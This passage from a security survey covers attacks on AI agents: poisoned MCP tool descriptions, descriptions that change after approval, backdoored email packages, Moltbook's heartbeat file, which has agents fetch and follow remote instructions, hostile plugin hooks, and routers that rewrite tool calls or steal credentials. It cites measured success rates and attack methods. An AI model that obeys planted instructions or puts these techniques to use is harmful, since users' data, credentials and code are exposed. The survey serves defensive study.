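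A malicious instruction has to be worded for the place where it appears in the prompt. Wang and colleagues took instructions from InjecAgent, an older test set that hides them in the results of tool calls, and moved them into tool descriptions. Almost none worked on Qwen3-8b, while descriptions written specifically for the attack succeeded in 14.0% of cases without reasoning and 41.8% with it. A tool result reaches the model just as it decides what to do next, but a description is there from the start among many others, so the attacker has to specify when the model should act and give a plausible reason.

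Models rarely detected the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in under 3% of cases. Most attacks that failed did so because the model ignored the description. Safety training against harmful content helped little, because reading a file or sending an email is normal for an agent.

The 36.5% figure counts tool calls that a model proposed, and a careful client could still have stopped some of them. On the other hand, in 18.9% of the failed attacks, the model called the poisoned tool directly. These calls were scored as failures because they are less stealthy, but they might still be enough for a hostile server operator.

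All of those models are now old. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)*, tested newer ones in simulated copies of services such as Gmail, Slack and PayPal. An attacking agent had up to ten rounds to refine each attack against an agent running GPT-5.1. The researchers then replayed the successful attacks against other agents. The table gives the success rates for attacks that relied on tool descriptions alone.

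| Model | Agent software | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | OpenClaw | 21.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Code | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 41.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenClaw | 42.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | OpenAI Agents SDK | 50.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | OpenAI Agents SDK | 56.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Google ADK | 63.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | OpenClaw | 63.8% |

When the researchers directly asked the agents to pursue the same malicious goals, nearly all refused. The agents were also less likely to follow malicious instructions in ordinary data than in tool descriptions. Instructions planted in data such as emails and web pages succeeded 26.7% of the time against Gemini 3 Pro and 19.7% against Claude Sonnet 4.5.

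For this kind of attack, the choice of model seems to matter at least as much as the agent software around it. Chen and colleagues credit OpenClaw's low rate with GPT-5.5 to its safeguards against outside tools, but that explanation is doubtful because OpenClaw had the highest rate in the table with DeepSeek's model. GPT-5.2's rate differed by only about seven points between the two frameworks they ran it in.

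These rates cannot show whether models have improved since MCPTox, because the newer attacks had already succeeded against one strong agent before they were tried on the others. An attacker who refined a description against the actual target would probably do better than the table suggests. The agents resisted more when handling payments, shopping and travel bookings, where they often ignored even obvious instructions in tool descriptions.

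### Winning the agent's choice

A malicious tool can also do harm without a hidden instruction in its description. Once the agent picks it, the tool's operator receives whatever the agent puts in the parameters. A reviewer could therefore read the whole description and find nothing wrong.

Mo, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Attractive Metadata Attack*, automated the writing of such descriptions. A language model drafts a batch of tools, each with a name, a description and a list of parameters. A test agent then works through a fixed set of requests with the usual tools and one of the drafts available. If the agent picks the draft for a share *p* of the requests, and picked the earlier draft it came from for a share *p₀*, the draft's score is

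*p* + λ(*p* − *p₀*),

where λ sets how much credit an improvement earns. The highest-scoring drafts go back to the language model as the basis for the next batch, until one of them wins often enough or the rounds run out.

The researchers tested the resulting tools on four models in ten simulated jobs, such as managing a share portfolio. Each agent held 11 personal details about a fictional user and was instructed not to disclose them. The malicious tool included parameters requesting those details. When the attacker knew the agent's field and its other tools, the attack succeeded 81% of the time with GPT-4o-mini and about 95% with Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. The agents passed on nearly all the details requested. The three open models still finished at least 97% of their tasks, so task failures would rarely have alerted their users.

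The often-quoted success rates of 81–95% apply only to this well-informed attacker. When the attacker knew neither the agent's field nor its tools, the rate fell to 83% with Gemma, 77% with Llama, 39% with Qwen and 23% with GPT-4o-mini. A platform operator is usually well informed, because it can see which tools its customers connect and what they use them for.

Much of the effect also appeared without repeated testing. When the researchers just asked a language model to write an appealing malicious tool, the well-informed version of the attack succeeded 72–90% of the time. A blunt command to use a certain tool succeeded in 76–92% of cases and beat the optimised wording on GPT-4o-mini. The optimised descriptions are more useful to an attacker mainly because they contain no command for a filter to find. Adding a warning to the agent's instructions to reject suspicious tools lowered the well-informed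 attacker's success by less than seven points on every model. It is uncertain how far these results apply to current models, since the four tested date from 2024 and early 2025.

Words such as "comprehensive" and "insight" made the agents more likely to choose a tool. Honest developers use these words too, which makes this attack hard to distinguish from ordinary marketing.

### How a description changes after approval

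Even a careful check of a tool description covers only the version that the server sent at the time. When an agent connects to a server, the client requests the server's list of tools, which includes their names, descriptions and parameters. The user or an administrator looks at some of this and accepts it. When the client later requests the list again, the server can return a description with an extra paragraph. If the client recorded only that the user had approved the server, it passes the new text to the model. This change after approval is often called a rug pull.

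In June 2026, Microsoft described how such an attack could happen in a company. A finance team builds an agent in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's software for making agents, and connects it to an outside server that checks suppliers' bank details. The manager responsible for the service approves the server without a separate security review. After what might be months of normal use, a developer at the supplier changes the tool's description but not its name or summary. The new text includes an instruction to collect the last 30 unpaid invoices and attach a summary to the agent's next check, supposedly to help detect fraud. An analyst asks a routine question about a supplier and gets a normal answer, while the server sends the invoice data to the attacker.

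The company has allowed every action in this example, since the agent may read invoices and contact that server. Microsoft reports that attackers used the underlying techniques against a growing range of business agents in 2026, but it names no victim, so it is hard to judge how common the full sequence is.

The current MCP specification allows for changes to tool lists. A server that supports change notices should send one to clients that have subscribed to them, but a hostile server can choose not to. The notice indicates only that the list has changed. The client then fetches the new list, and the specification does not require it to ask the user for approval again. The main changes that Model Context Protocol announced in July 2026 did not include such a requirement.

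That release did add an expiry time to each tool list, which is five minutes in the specification's example. *Caching hints*, a guide to Model Context Protocol's Python software, explains that the expiry time sets how long clients may reuse a list, and that clients are free to ignore it. It is meant to reduce traffic. When the time runs out, the client fetches a list of whatever tools the server now offers.

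A client can detect a changed tool description only if it saves the approved version and compares each new one with it. According to *MCP Rug Pull Attacks*, by the security vendor SecureW2, most clients do not do this. Copilot Studio can be configured to require a new approval when a description changes; otherwise, the change takes effect without review. Microsoft's *MCP Security Gateway* specifies a separate checkpoint that compares a hash of each description and parameter list with a stored hash.

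Microsoft also advises companies to scan descriptions for commands that do not belong in documentation. This should catch crude attacks, but many honest descriptions contain commands, and the descriptions that Mo and colleagues produced work without them. The evidence for defences in general is thin. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and found 660 cases in which a source matched a safeguard to an attack. Only 278 of these included a direct assessment of whether the safeguard worked.

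### A flaw in Cursor's approvals

Articles about rug pulls often cite CVE-2025-54136, a publicly catalogued flaw in one product, Cursor. The flaw allowed a change to a start-up command rather than a tool description.

Cursor reads a configuration file that lists a project's MCP servers and the commands that start the local ones. Teams often keep this file in a shared code repository. In versions up to 1.2.4, Cursor tied the user's approval to the server's name in the file. A colleague could add a harmless command, wait for others to approve it, and then replace it with a malicious one under the same name. Cursor would run the new command on their machines without asking again. The attacker needed write access to the repository, or some other way to edit the file, but did not need to control an MCP server.

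Security researchers at Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor in July 2025, and version 1.3 fixed it by asking for approval again when the entry changes. This protects the configuration file, but it would not by itself reveal that a remote server had rewritten its tool descriptions, because the server's entry contains its address, which stays the same.

### When only the code changes

A tool's code can also change after approval. In September 2025, the security company Koi Security reported that postmark-mcp, an npm package that let agents send email through Postmark, had been copying users' messages to its developer. Earlier versions had worked as advertised, but version 1.0.16 added one line of code that put an outside address in the BCC field of every email.

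The tool still sent email, as described. The model chose the right tool, filled in the right recipient and received a normal confirmation, so it saw nothing suspicious. A client that compared descriptions would have found no change, and a user who inspected every argument before approving the call would still have missed the extra address, because the package added it after approval.

Postmark had nothing to do with the package, which an independent developer had published under a name that suggested otherwise. It had about 1,500 downloads a week. Koi Security estimated from this that some 300 organisations used it, guessing at how many downloads led to regular use. The developer removed the package from npm after Koi Security made contact, but copies already installed would go on forwarding email until their owners deleted them.

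Users of postmark-mcp could at least have compared the new version's files with the old ones. A remote server's code runs on somebody else's machine, and the operator can change it without publishing anything.

### What a hosting platform adds

A platform that hosts other people's servers can alter the descriptions of many honest developers' tools at once, while a dishonest developer can poison only their own tools. At Smithery, one token gave access to more than 3,000 applications.

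The host may be able to change tool descriptions without changing the developers' code. Next Gen Operator's *ai tools gone wrong*, a newsletter article, points out that whoever runs GitHub's MCP server can replace its tool descriptions through an environment variable, a setting that a program reads from the machine it runs on. On a hosting platform, the host can control those settings. The running program would still match GitHub's published source, even though the model received different descriptions. A host can also rewrite a server's replies after the server sends them, regardless of the program's settings.

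A host could favour its own tools with the subtler method that Mo and colleagues tested. It could make its own descriptions slightly more appealing and its competitors' slightly duller, without stating anything false. Developers of the competing tools might see their traffic fall without knowing why.

The host can also show different text to different agents. Since July, according to Model Context Protocol (2026), tool lists no longer vary from one connection to the next. They may still vary with the credentials a client presents, so that a server can offer each customer only the tools they have permission to use. A hostile host would use those same credentials to pick out a victim. The exception does not allow a server to reword the same tool for one customer, but a client sees only its own list and cannot tell whether others received the same one. An auditor with a separate account could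 get clean descriptions every time, much as administrators of sites that used polyfill.io saw normal pages.

If a server marks its tool list as public, a company's gateway may cache one copy and serve it to all its users. This makes it harder to target one person behind the gateway, but a poisoned copy would reach all of them. A host that wanted to target one person could mark the list as private, which is the default in the Python software.

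Many hosts also control the data that the tools return, and malicious data and tool descriptions can reinforce each other. In the tests by Chen and colleagues on GPT-5.2 in the OpenAI Agents SDK, attacks through tool descriptions alone succeeded 50.1% of the time, while attacks that also used planted data succeeded 65.6% of the time.

The honest developer would struggle to notice this, because the source code still contains the original description and a test from the developer's own account may return it unchanged. A customer who discovered the poisoned text would probably blame the developer, whose name is on the tool.

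## What happens when an agent keeps fetching instructions from a site that can rewrite them?

A client can detect a changed tool description if it kept a copy of the one its user approved. With some skills, the client has no approved instructions to compare against, because the skill tells the agent to return to a website regularly and follow whatever instructions it finds there. The best-known example comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Agents post, comment and vote on the site, and their owners are only supposed to watch.

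### How agents joined Moltbook

Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that people connect to their messaging apps, email and files. To join, an owner sent the agent a single message asking it to read a file called skill.md on moltbook.com and follow the instructions. Willison (2026) quoted the file's commands in *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now*. The first commands created a folder among the agent's skills and downloaded four files into it, including skill.md and a second set of instructions called heartbeat.md.

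The agent then opened its own account. According to a copy of the early skill file on skills.sh, a directory of skills, the agent sent Moltbook a name and a description and got back an API key, which works like a password, and a link for its owner. The owner claimed the agent by posting a tweet.

The last step was to add Moltbook to the agent's list of periodic tasks, so that the agent would keep coming back. OpenClaw has a "heartbeat" that wakes the agent at intervals to work through this list. If at least four hours had passed since its last visit, the agent had to fetch heartbeat.md from the site "and follow it", then record the time.

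The developer Shemesh describes heartbeat.md as a routine in which the agent checks for a newer version of the skill, reads its messages, browses the feed and decides whether to post. Moltbook published plain text documents instead of the software kit most platforms would ship, so any agent that could fetch a page could join. This also let the site, then a few days old, quickly add a feature or fix a mistake without asking thousands of owners to install an update.

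### What control of the site allowed

Each owner agreed to this arrangement once, and from then on whoever controlled moltbook.com could send every participating agent new text several times a day. Acting on that text was part of the agent's task list. The usual defence against prompt injection, having the model treat a web page as information rather than as orders, helps much less when the owner has in effect ordered the agent to obey the page. A model might still refuse a blatant request, such as sending its owner's passwords to a stranger, but it would have little reason to question a new step that looked like part of the routine.

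Websites constantly change the scripts they send to browsers, but a browser mostly confines each script to its own page. An OpenClaw agent has no such boundary unless its owner builds one, so it would carry out new instructions with the same accounts, files and commands it uses for everything else. Willison noted that some people bought separate computers to run OpenClaw, but still connected it to their private email.

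Willison warned of the danger on 30 January, two days after the launch, when the site's front page showed 32,912 agents. Willison wrote that users had better hope the owner never "rug pulls or has their site compromised", because their agents had been told to fetch instructions from the site and follow them.

The four-hour interval would have slowed an attack only a little, since someone who replaced the heartbeat file for five hours would probably have reached most of the agents then running. A later copy of the skill, on Implexa, sets the interval at 30 minutes, so agents that joined with that version would have picked up a hostile file much sooner. Agents that joined earlier would have kept the longer interval unless a new instruction in the heartbeat file shortened it.

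The site could probably also have singled out one agent. The skill's download commands do not include the agent's key, so a request for heartbeat.md does not by itself identify the agent. But the agent then uses its key to read its messages, usually from the same network address, so the operator could match the two requests.

The copy of Moltbook's skill on ClawHub, a directory for OpenClaw skills, includes a prominent warning that agents should never send their API key to any domain except Moltbook's own, and should refuse any request to do so from a tool, agent or prompt. This is sound advice against impostors, but it cannot protect agents from a hostile owner of Moltbook, who issues the keys and could delete the warning.

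Copying a skill can also give someone else control. Open Skill Index's *Awesome-omni-skill moltbook* is a republished version whose heartbeat entry points to a file in another organisation's GitHub repository. Nothing suggests this organisation means harm, but it now decides what those agents do at each visit. Other sites have adopted the same design. Molt Directory lists a skill for Moltpad, and that skill's heartbeat entry tells the agent to reinstall the skill whenever the site offers a newer version, then fetch and follow the site's instructions.

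### The exposed database

Moltbook was nearly compromised the day after Willison's warning. In *Hacking Moltbook*, the cloud security company Wiz describes how its researchers browsed the site as ordinary visitors and within minutes found a database key in the code that Moltbook sent to every browser. Supabase, the service behind the database, intends such keys to be public. They are safe as long as the developer sets rules for which records each visitor may see or change, but Moltbook had not set any. Schlicht had said publicly that AI wrote all of the site's code.

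The key gave access to the whole database, which held login tokens for 1.5 million agents, 35,000 email addresses and agents' private messages. Some of the messages contained keys for other services, including OpenAI's. Anyone with the tokens could have posted as any agent on the site. The researchers could also write to the database. After Moltbook closed off the most sensitive tables, they changed the title and text of a live post, which proved that any visitor could still plant instructions where agents would read them.

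Moltbook reacted quickly. Wiz reported the flaw at 22:06 UTC on 31 January, and Moltbook blocked write access at 00:44 on 1 February and secured the last tables at 01:00. The site had been open to the public for only about four days, but another security researcher, Jameson O'Reilly, had found the same flaw independently. An attacker might have found it too.

This was less serious than what Willison feared. Wiz demonstrated changes to posts, not to heartbeat.md. Posts have less power over an agent because its task list doesn't include obeying them. Shemesh describes the instruction files as documents on a content delivery network, which suggests that the database key would not have been enough to change them.

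The figure of 1.5 million agents also overstates how many people were at risk. The database listed about 17,000 human owners, and Wiz found that anyone could register huge numbers of accounts with a simple loop. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (Garcia, 2026) found roughly 185,000 active agents across more than 4 million posts. It is hard to estimate from these numbers how many agents fetched the heartbeat file, because a person posting through a script would never have fetched it and an agent that never posted might have fetched it for months.

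### Meta's purchase

Meta bought Moltbook in March 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta hired Schlicht and the site's other founder, Ben Parr, and did not disclose the price. According to The Next Web's *Meta has bought Moltbook, the AI agent ‘social network’*, the two were due to join Meta's AI research unit on 16 March, once the deal closed.

The purchase gave Meta control over what the agents fetched, because their task lists still pointed to the same web address. The purchase is not evidence of hostility, since Meta confirmed it publicly and hiring the founders of a widely discussed product is an ordinary reason to buy a company.

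Tsai (2026) quotes a social media post reporting that Moltbook, under Meta, had cancelled every agent's API key and that owners who wanted a new one had to pass a human verification check and accept new terms. None of the hostile buyers of polyfill.io, Essential Plugin or QuickLens had done this. The change gave owners a chance to decide whether to keep taking part. It would not have stopped the fetching by itself, because agents did not need a key to download heartbeat.md. An agent that could no longer post could still follow the site's instructions until its owner removed the entry from its task list.

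Digital Today, citing Business Insider, reports that the new terms make users fully responsible for what their agents do. That seems reasonable when an agent posts something defamatory. It would be much less fair if an agent did damage by following the heartbeat file, which Moltbook writes and most owners probably never read.

Moltbook was still running under Meta in late 2026. In June it claimed about 2.9 million registered agents, of which about 207,000 had passed human verification. There is no public evidence that Meta has used the heartbeat file against the agents' owners, though an instruction sent to only a few agents might have gone unnoticed.

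### A skill that passed every scanner

A skill can depend on a website much less visibly than Moltbook's did. In June 2026, the security firm AIR published a skill called brand-landingpage for building web pages with Stitch, Google's design tool. According to The Hacker News, its instructions were to install Stitch's software by following the documentation at stitch-design.ai. AIR owned that domain, although the name suggested it was Google's.

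At first the link led to Google's documentation. AIR submitted the skill to a collection of 156 skills whose GitHub page had about 36,000 stars, and the maintainers accepted it after a few days. An Instagram advert aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers brought in more users. Once enough people had installed the skill, AIR replaced the page behind the link with instructions for agents to download and run a script. The script sent the user's email address to AIR and did nothing else.

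AIR had tested the skill against scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh, and all of them had marked it safe. The scanners examined the files in the package, which stayed harmless throughout. Following the link would not have helped much, because the page was genuine at the time of the scan. A saved fingerprint of the skill would still have matched, because the change was made to a page outside the skill.

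Other sources provide good independent evidence of this weakness. Three weeks before AIR's report, Trail of Bits, another security company, bypassed ClawHub's detector, Cisco's scanner and the scanners skills.sh uses, as VPN Central's *Trail of Bits says AI skill scanners from ClawHub, Cisco, and skills.sh* also reports. An attacker can keep revising a skill and rerunning a scanner until the skill passes. Anthropic's documentation had already warned that skills that fetch outside pages are risky because the content can change after someone reviews the skill.

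The evidence for the numbers is weaker. AIR says it reached roughly 26,000 agents, counting them by the addresses its script sent back. AIR is the only source for this figure and for the claims that some of the agents were on corporate accounts and that it could have taken full control of all of them. The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* repeats the figure but attributes it to AIR. AIR was also launching its own marketplace of managed skills, so it had a commercial reason to make the danger look large. The method would work just as well even if the true number were much smaller.

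### Updates that bypass the model

In both of these cases the model had to read a page and follow its instructions, so a suspicious model could have refused. A hook removes this obstacle. It is a setting that makes the harness itself run a command whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session or a change to a file, and the model may never see the command. Developers use hooks for chores like recording what an agent did.

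Plugins for agents can include hooks, and an update can add new ones. *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies an attack in which someone publishes a harmless plugin, waits for people to install it, and then adds a hostile hook under the same name. In one demonstration, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, loaded three new hooks from an update without notifying the user or asking for permission.

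For the main experiment, the researchers wrote 40 attack cases, which included stealing credentials, tampering with source code and altering the tool results that the model reads. They adapted each case to seven harnesses and ran each harness with up to five model services, making 25 combinations and 1,000 runs. The runs used temporary machines and fake data. An attack counted as successful only if a separate check confirmed its full effect. Attacks succeeded in 770 runs, partly succeeded in 34 and failed in 196. No harness explicitly blocked an attack.

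| Harness | Successful attacks | Variation between models (standard deviation, percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 52.5% | 2.5 |
| Codex CLI | 65.0% | 0 |
| OpenHarness | 71.7% | 9.6 |
| OpenClaw | 81.9% | 1.1 |
| OpenCode | 90.6% | 4.5 |
| WorkBuddy | 90.8% | 9.4 |
| Hermes | 92.5% | 7.1 |

The choice of model made almost no difference to the attack's success in Codex CLI, OpenClaw and Claude Code. Where it did matter, Li and colleagues attribute this to differences in how models use tools, which affected whether the event that triggers the hook occurred. The attacker's goal mattered more. Averaged across harnesses, attempts to gain extra privileges succeeded 93.5% of the time, compared with 41.7% for attempts to set up remote control of the machine and 55.3% for attempts to keep a lasting foothold. Restrictions on network and file access limited the last two, so ordinary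 limits on what a program may do gave some protection even though the attack went undetected.

The researchers also compared hooks with poisoned tool descriptions, using 50 attack targets from MCPTox. Hooks that carried out the attack directly succeeded in 46 cases. Hooks that only showed the model the malicious description and let it decide whether to act succeeded in 28. The researchers attribute the difference to removing the model's choice, but that explains only part of it, because the hook never ran in 12 of the 50 description cases. When the hook did run, the attack worked in about three-quarters of cases.

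Scanning did poorly here too. Microsoft Defender detected none of 40 malicious plugin packages, and it still missed 19 when combined with two sets of rules that the researchers configured themselves. It would be better for the harness to ask the user for permission again whenever an update adds or changes a hook. Li and colleagues report that attacks never succeeded when new hooks could not inherit the plugin's existing permission, but this is true almost by definition, since a hook without permission does not run. They did not test whether users would read such a request or just approve it.

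The overall success rate of 77% applies only after someone has installed the plugin and received the hostile update. The study did not measure how often either would happen.

### Names that nobody owns

An attacker can sometimes gain an agent's trust just by registering an unclaimed name. Many companies publish llms.txt files, which describe a website or product in a form that language models can easily read. These files often name software packages to install or other sites to visit. If nobody has registered one of those names, the attacker can register it and control what the agent receives.

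Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, reports that researchers at an Israeli startup searched 6,214 domains belonging to defence contractors, Fortune 500 companies and large technology firms for llms.txt files that pointed to unregistered package or domain names. They found 8,265 llms.txt files, counting a longer variant of the format. Of these, 120 (about 1.5%), each on a different site, pointed to at least one unregistered name.

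The researchers then registered a handful of the names and published packages that did nothing except contact their server when a machine ran them. The first reply from a Fortune 500 company came within an hour, and a few dozen more followed from other large companies and from startups. The packages also recorded which programs had started each installation. These included coding agents such as Claude, OpenAI's Codex and Hermes, although Schneier does not say how many installations involved each one.

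Some of these names may have had an owner who let them lapse, while others may never have had one. Alon Hertz, one of the researchers, said the danger comes when someone claims an abandoned name. The company's own file doesn't change, so an agent that checks it for changes will find none. If a stranger has registered the name before the agent follows the link, a check that the name exists will also succeed. The company could fix this by registering the names or removing them from its file, but it first has to notice that they are free.

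## What can a router between an agent and its model do?

An owner can keep an agent away from outside skills and unknown packages, but the agent still has to reach its model. If it connects through a router, the router's operator can read everything the agent sends to the model and change any response.

### Why encryption does not help

Encryption protects a message between two endpoints. When a developer enters a router's address in an agent's settings, the router becomes one of those endpoints, so it can read every prompt and reply even if the connections on both sides of it are secure.

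*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the router with an attacker on the network, who has to break the encryption between an agent and its provider, forge a certificate or hijack the route. A router needs none of this, because the user chose to send traffic through it. Stricter certificate checks would only confirm that the agent had reached the right router. Encrypting everything from the agent to the provider would shut the router out, but it would also hide the fields the router needs to do its job.

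A harness treats the tool calls it receives as written by the model. This is safe on a direct connection, but a router in between can change the calls, and the harness cannot verify them because providers do not sign them. In practice, users who agree to let a router read their traffic also let it control what their agents run.

Many applications let users supply their own connection to a model. Luo and colleagues looked at the 60 most-used applications on OpenRouter, a large commercial router. This option made sense for 25 of them, and 23 of those offered it.

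### Changing the reply instead of misleading the model

Prompt injection works only if the model follows the planted text. A router can avoid this obstacle by changing a good reply on its way back to the agent. Safety training can't prevent this because the change happens after the model has replied.

Luo and colleagues compared the two methods on a general agent benchmark. Rewriting a single field of the model's reply made the agent take the attacker's action in 89.1% of tasks, and the agent still completed the user's request. Prompt injection succeeded in 42.6% of tasks.

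They also tested changes that would be hard for a developer to see. A model fixed real bugs in Django, a framework for building websites, and the router altered one edit so that the program still worked but had a security weakness. In 69.0% of cases, the public tests passed and a hidden security test failed. On APPS, a larger set of programming problems, 99.7% of the solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. The router could also have the same model reword the explanation around the change, so that the style wouldn't reveal it. A developer who found the flaw months later would probably blame the model.

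The researchers designed these attacks and ran them through a router they controlled. The results are good evidence of what a router can do, but they don't measure how many routers attack agents this way.

### What 428 routers did

In *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) looked for hostile routers in the market for cheap access to models. They bought access to 28 routers from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free routers from public online communities.

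*Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (2026), a detailed account of the full paper, describes how the researchers tested each router. They opened an account, connected a coding agent in an isolated environment, and gave it realistic tasks. They executed every tool call that came back and watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and processes. They also sent canary credentials through the routers. Nobody has a legitimate reason to use these keys, so any use shows that someone read the message containing them.

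The paper defines two main attacks, payload injection and secret exfiltration, and two variants of payload injection that are harder to catch.

| Attack class | What the router does | Paid routers (of 28) | Free routers (of 400) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payload injection | Changes a tool call so that the agent runs the attacker's command | 1 | 8 |
| Dependency-targeted injection | Changes an install command so that the agent installs the attacker's package | Included above | Included above |
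| Conditional delivery | Makes these changes only when chosen conditions hold | 0 | 2 |
| Secret exfiltration | Copies credentials and leaves the messages unchanged | 0 | 17 used a planted Amazon cloud key; 1 emptied a planted wallet |

The wallet held less than $50 in Ethereum, a cryptocurrency. The 18 routers mentioned earlier that abused credentials are this one and the 17 that used the cloud keys.

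Two routers used conditional delivery, a form of selective activation in which the attack runs only when certain conditions are met. One did nothing malicious during the first 50 requests. The other altered replies only if the project was written in Rust or Go and the agent was running commands without asking its user. A customer who tried either router for an afternoon could easily have concluded that it was safe. Liu and colleagues may have missed other routers because their tests never met the conditions, so their count of nine is a minimum. Longer testing would only partly solve this problem.

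The count of credential thefts is also a minimum, because a router was counted only if somebody later used the planted key. A router that stored keys to sell later would have looked honest. There is some evidence of large-scale collection from September 2026. Huxiu's *中转站6TB”泄露* (2026) reports a claim that a security researcher found powerful credentials in about six terabytes of router data. The credentials were reportedly enough to take over internal systems at 19 technology companies, including Huawei and Xiaomi, and seven state research bodies and other key institutions. According to Dexter's *Исследователь купил 6 ТБ данных Anthropic Claude с китайского LLM-маршрутизатора* (2026), the researcher had bought the data, which consisted of traffic to Anthropic's Claude, from a Chinese router. The story rests on one person's account, so it is much weaker evidence than the planted keys.

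Paying for a router did not guarantee untampered replies. One of the 28 paid routers (3.6%) injected code, compared with 2% of the free routers, but there are too few cases for the difference to mean much. None of the paid routers stole credentials, but this doesn't mean much either, because a sample of 28 would show no theft about 30% of the time even if paid routers stole credentials as often as free ones.

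### How an honest router can pass on a hostile reply

Routers often buy access from other routers. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* repeats the paper's example of a developer who buys from a Taobao reseller. The reseller gets its access from an aggregator, the aggregator uses OpenRouter, and OpenRouter forwards the request to the company running the model. Every service in the chain can read and change the traffic, but the developer configured only the connection to the reseller. If one service alters a reply, the honest services that pass it on can't detect the change.

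Low prices make the chains attractive. In *An Inside Look at the Relay Market Powering Token Resellers and Fraud*, Lenhard (2026) found a Chinese service selling access to American models at 97.8% below the official price. A seller offering that discount is probably not paying the normal rate for its own access, and the customer can't see where that access comes from.

Liu and colleagues ran two "poisoning studies" in which they acted as the untrustworthy supplier. In the first, they leaked one of their own OpenAI keys on Chinese forums and in WeChat and Telegram groups where router operators spend time. Strangers used it to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4, and the traffic included more than seven Codex sessions. The researchers could not always tell whether the key had been used by a router operator, a service further along a chain, or somebody unconnected with routers. In any of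 these cases, the people running the Codex sessions had exposed their work to the key's owner.

For the second study, the researchers set up decoy relay servers with weak security on 20 domains and another 20 network addresses. Help Net Security's *Command integrity breaks in the LLM routing layer* reports more than 40,000 unauthorised access attempts from 147 addresses. Some of these were probably routine scans, but people then began sending real traffic through the decoys. About two billion tokens passed through them in 440 Codex sessions from 398 projects or machines, and the traffic exposed 99 credentials.

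The decoys are the more worrying result because they carried the replies and could have changed them, while the owner of a leaked key can probably only read the traffic. The researchers could have inserted commands into all 440 sessions. In 401 of them, the agent ran commands without asking its user, so even a crudely inserted command would have run. Many of these users had presumably signed up with another service and did not know the decoys existed.

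An organisation can avoid resellers by running its own router, but then it has to secure it. The compromised LiteLLM releases of March 2026 reached organisations that ran their own routers. Careless configuration can also let attackers in. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026) reports that Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM routers open to the internet, 294 of which accepted an example key as the administrator's password. A flaw in LiteLLM, fixed in August 2026, also let any user with a valid login make the router send its provider keys to an address the user chose.

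### Do large commercial routers behave like this?

*Your Agent Is Mine* samples one part of the router market. According to *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet*, most of the sampled routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and two open-source templates account for most of the free ones. The researchers left out business and invitation-only services, and they did not test OpenRouter. Their figures therefore shouldn't be used to estimate how often a large company's router alters replies.

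But the part of the market they did study is large. The security firm Team Cymru found more than 10,000 relay servers masking AI activity from China (Cimpanu, 2026, *Network of 10,000 AI servers masks Chinese malicious activity*).

The best evidence on a large router comes from Dragos, an industrial security company. Between July and November 2026, it sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services, each containing a unique web link and fake credentials. The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026) reports that attackers had been stealing data from three inference providers, the companies that run models for others, and that none of them knew until Dragos told them. In the largest breach, a thief took every test request sent during a few short periods in late October and tried some of the fake credentials within hours. The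 thief was evidently copying traffic as it arrived, because the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before they reached a model.

OpenRouter responded by removing three providers. It also withdrew 125 endpoints, the addresses at which providers offer particular models, from its Zero Data Retention option, under which providers should not store prompts. The company said the findings showed no breach of its own systems. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) notes that neither Dragos nor OpenRouter had named the providers, so the three Dragos found and the three OpenRouter removed may not be the same.

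The stolen requests included some marked Zero Data Retention. That option limits what a provider may keep, but does little to protect requests from an intruder who is copying them. Some providers also seemed to ignore such settings. MiniMax, a Chinese AI company, admitted that its security monitoring had extracted web links from some requests, including ones marked Zero Data Retention, and had opened some of those links. It reported no sign that prompts or replies had otherwise leaked, and it turned the mechanism off on the routes where it had confirmed the problem.

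Dragos also found undisclosed suppliers outside the Chinese resale market. One planted key passed through a router that quietly forwarded part of its traffic to an online marketplace, which gives each request to the cheapest seller. Some sellers there recorded the traffic and tried the passwords they found. Another seller added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt. The Hacker News reports that the router's operator has since told Dragos it stopped using the marketplace.

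These findings are mainly about data theft. Dragos's method would have missed most of what Liu and colleagues were looking for, because a planted key can reveal only that someone read a prompt, not that someone changed a tool call. The owner of a large router is probably less likely to tamper deliberately, because it has a brand and business contracts to lose. But nobody has published a comparable test of the replies that large routers deliver.

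### What coding agents do with an altered reply

Liu and colleagues built a hostile router, called Mine, to test whether agents would detect altered calls. They connected four agent frameworks to it, including Claude Code and Codex, and none checked whether a reply was genuine. Altered calls arrived in a valid form every time when the router injected an ordinary payload, and 99.6% of the time when it changed a package. But a permission request or a sandbox could still have stopped a call after it arrived.

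Fu and colleagues, in *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (July 2026), measured what the agents executed. They wrote 400 malicious tool calls, split evenly between running harmful code, adding faulty code, stealing private data and installing compromised software. Their test system, SIDEL, recorded agents working on three real bugs from open-source projects. It then replayed the recordings, each time inserting one malicious call at a random point and keeping everything else fixed, so any difference came from the insertion. Each configuration took 1,200 runs, one for every combination of call and bug.

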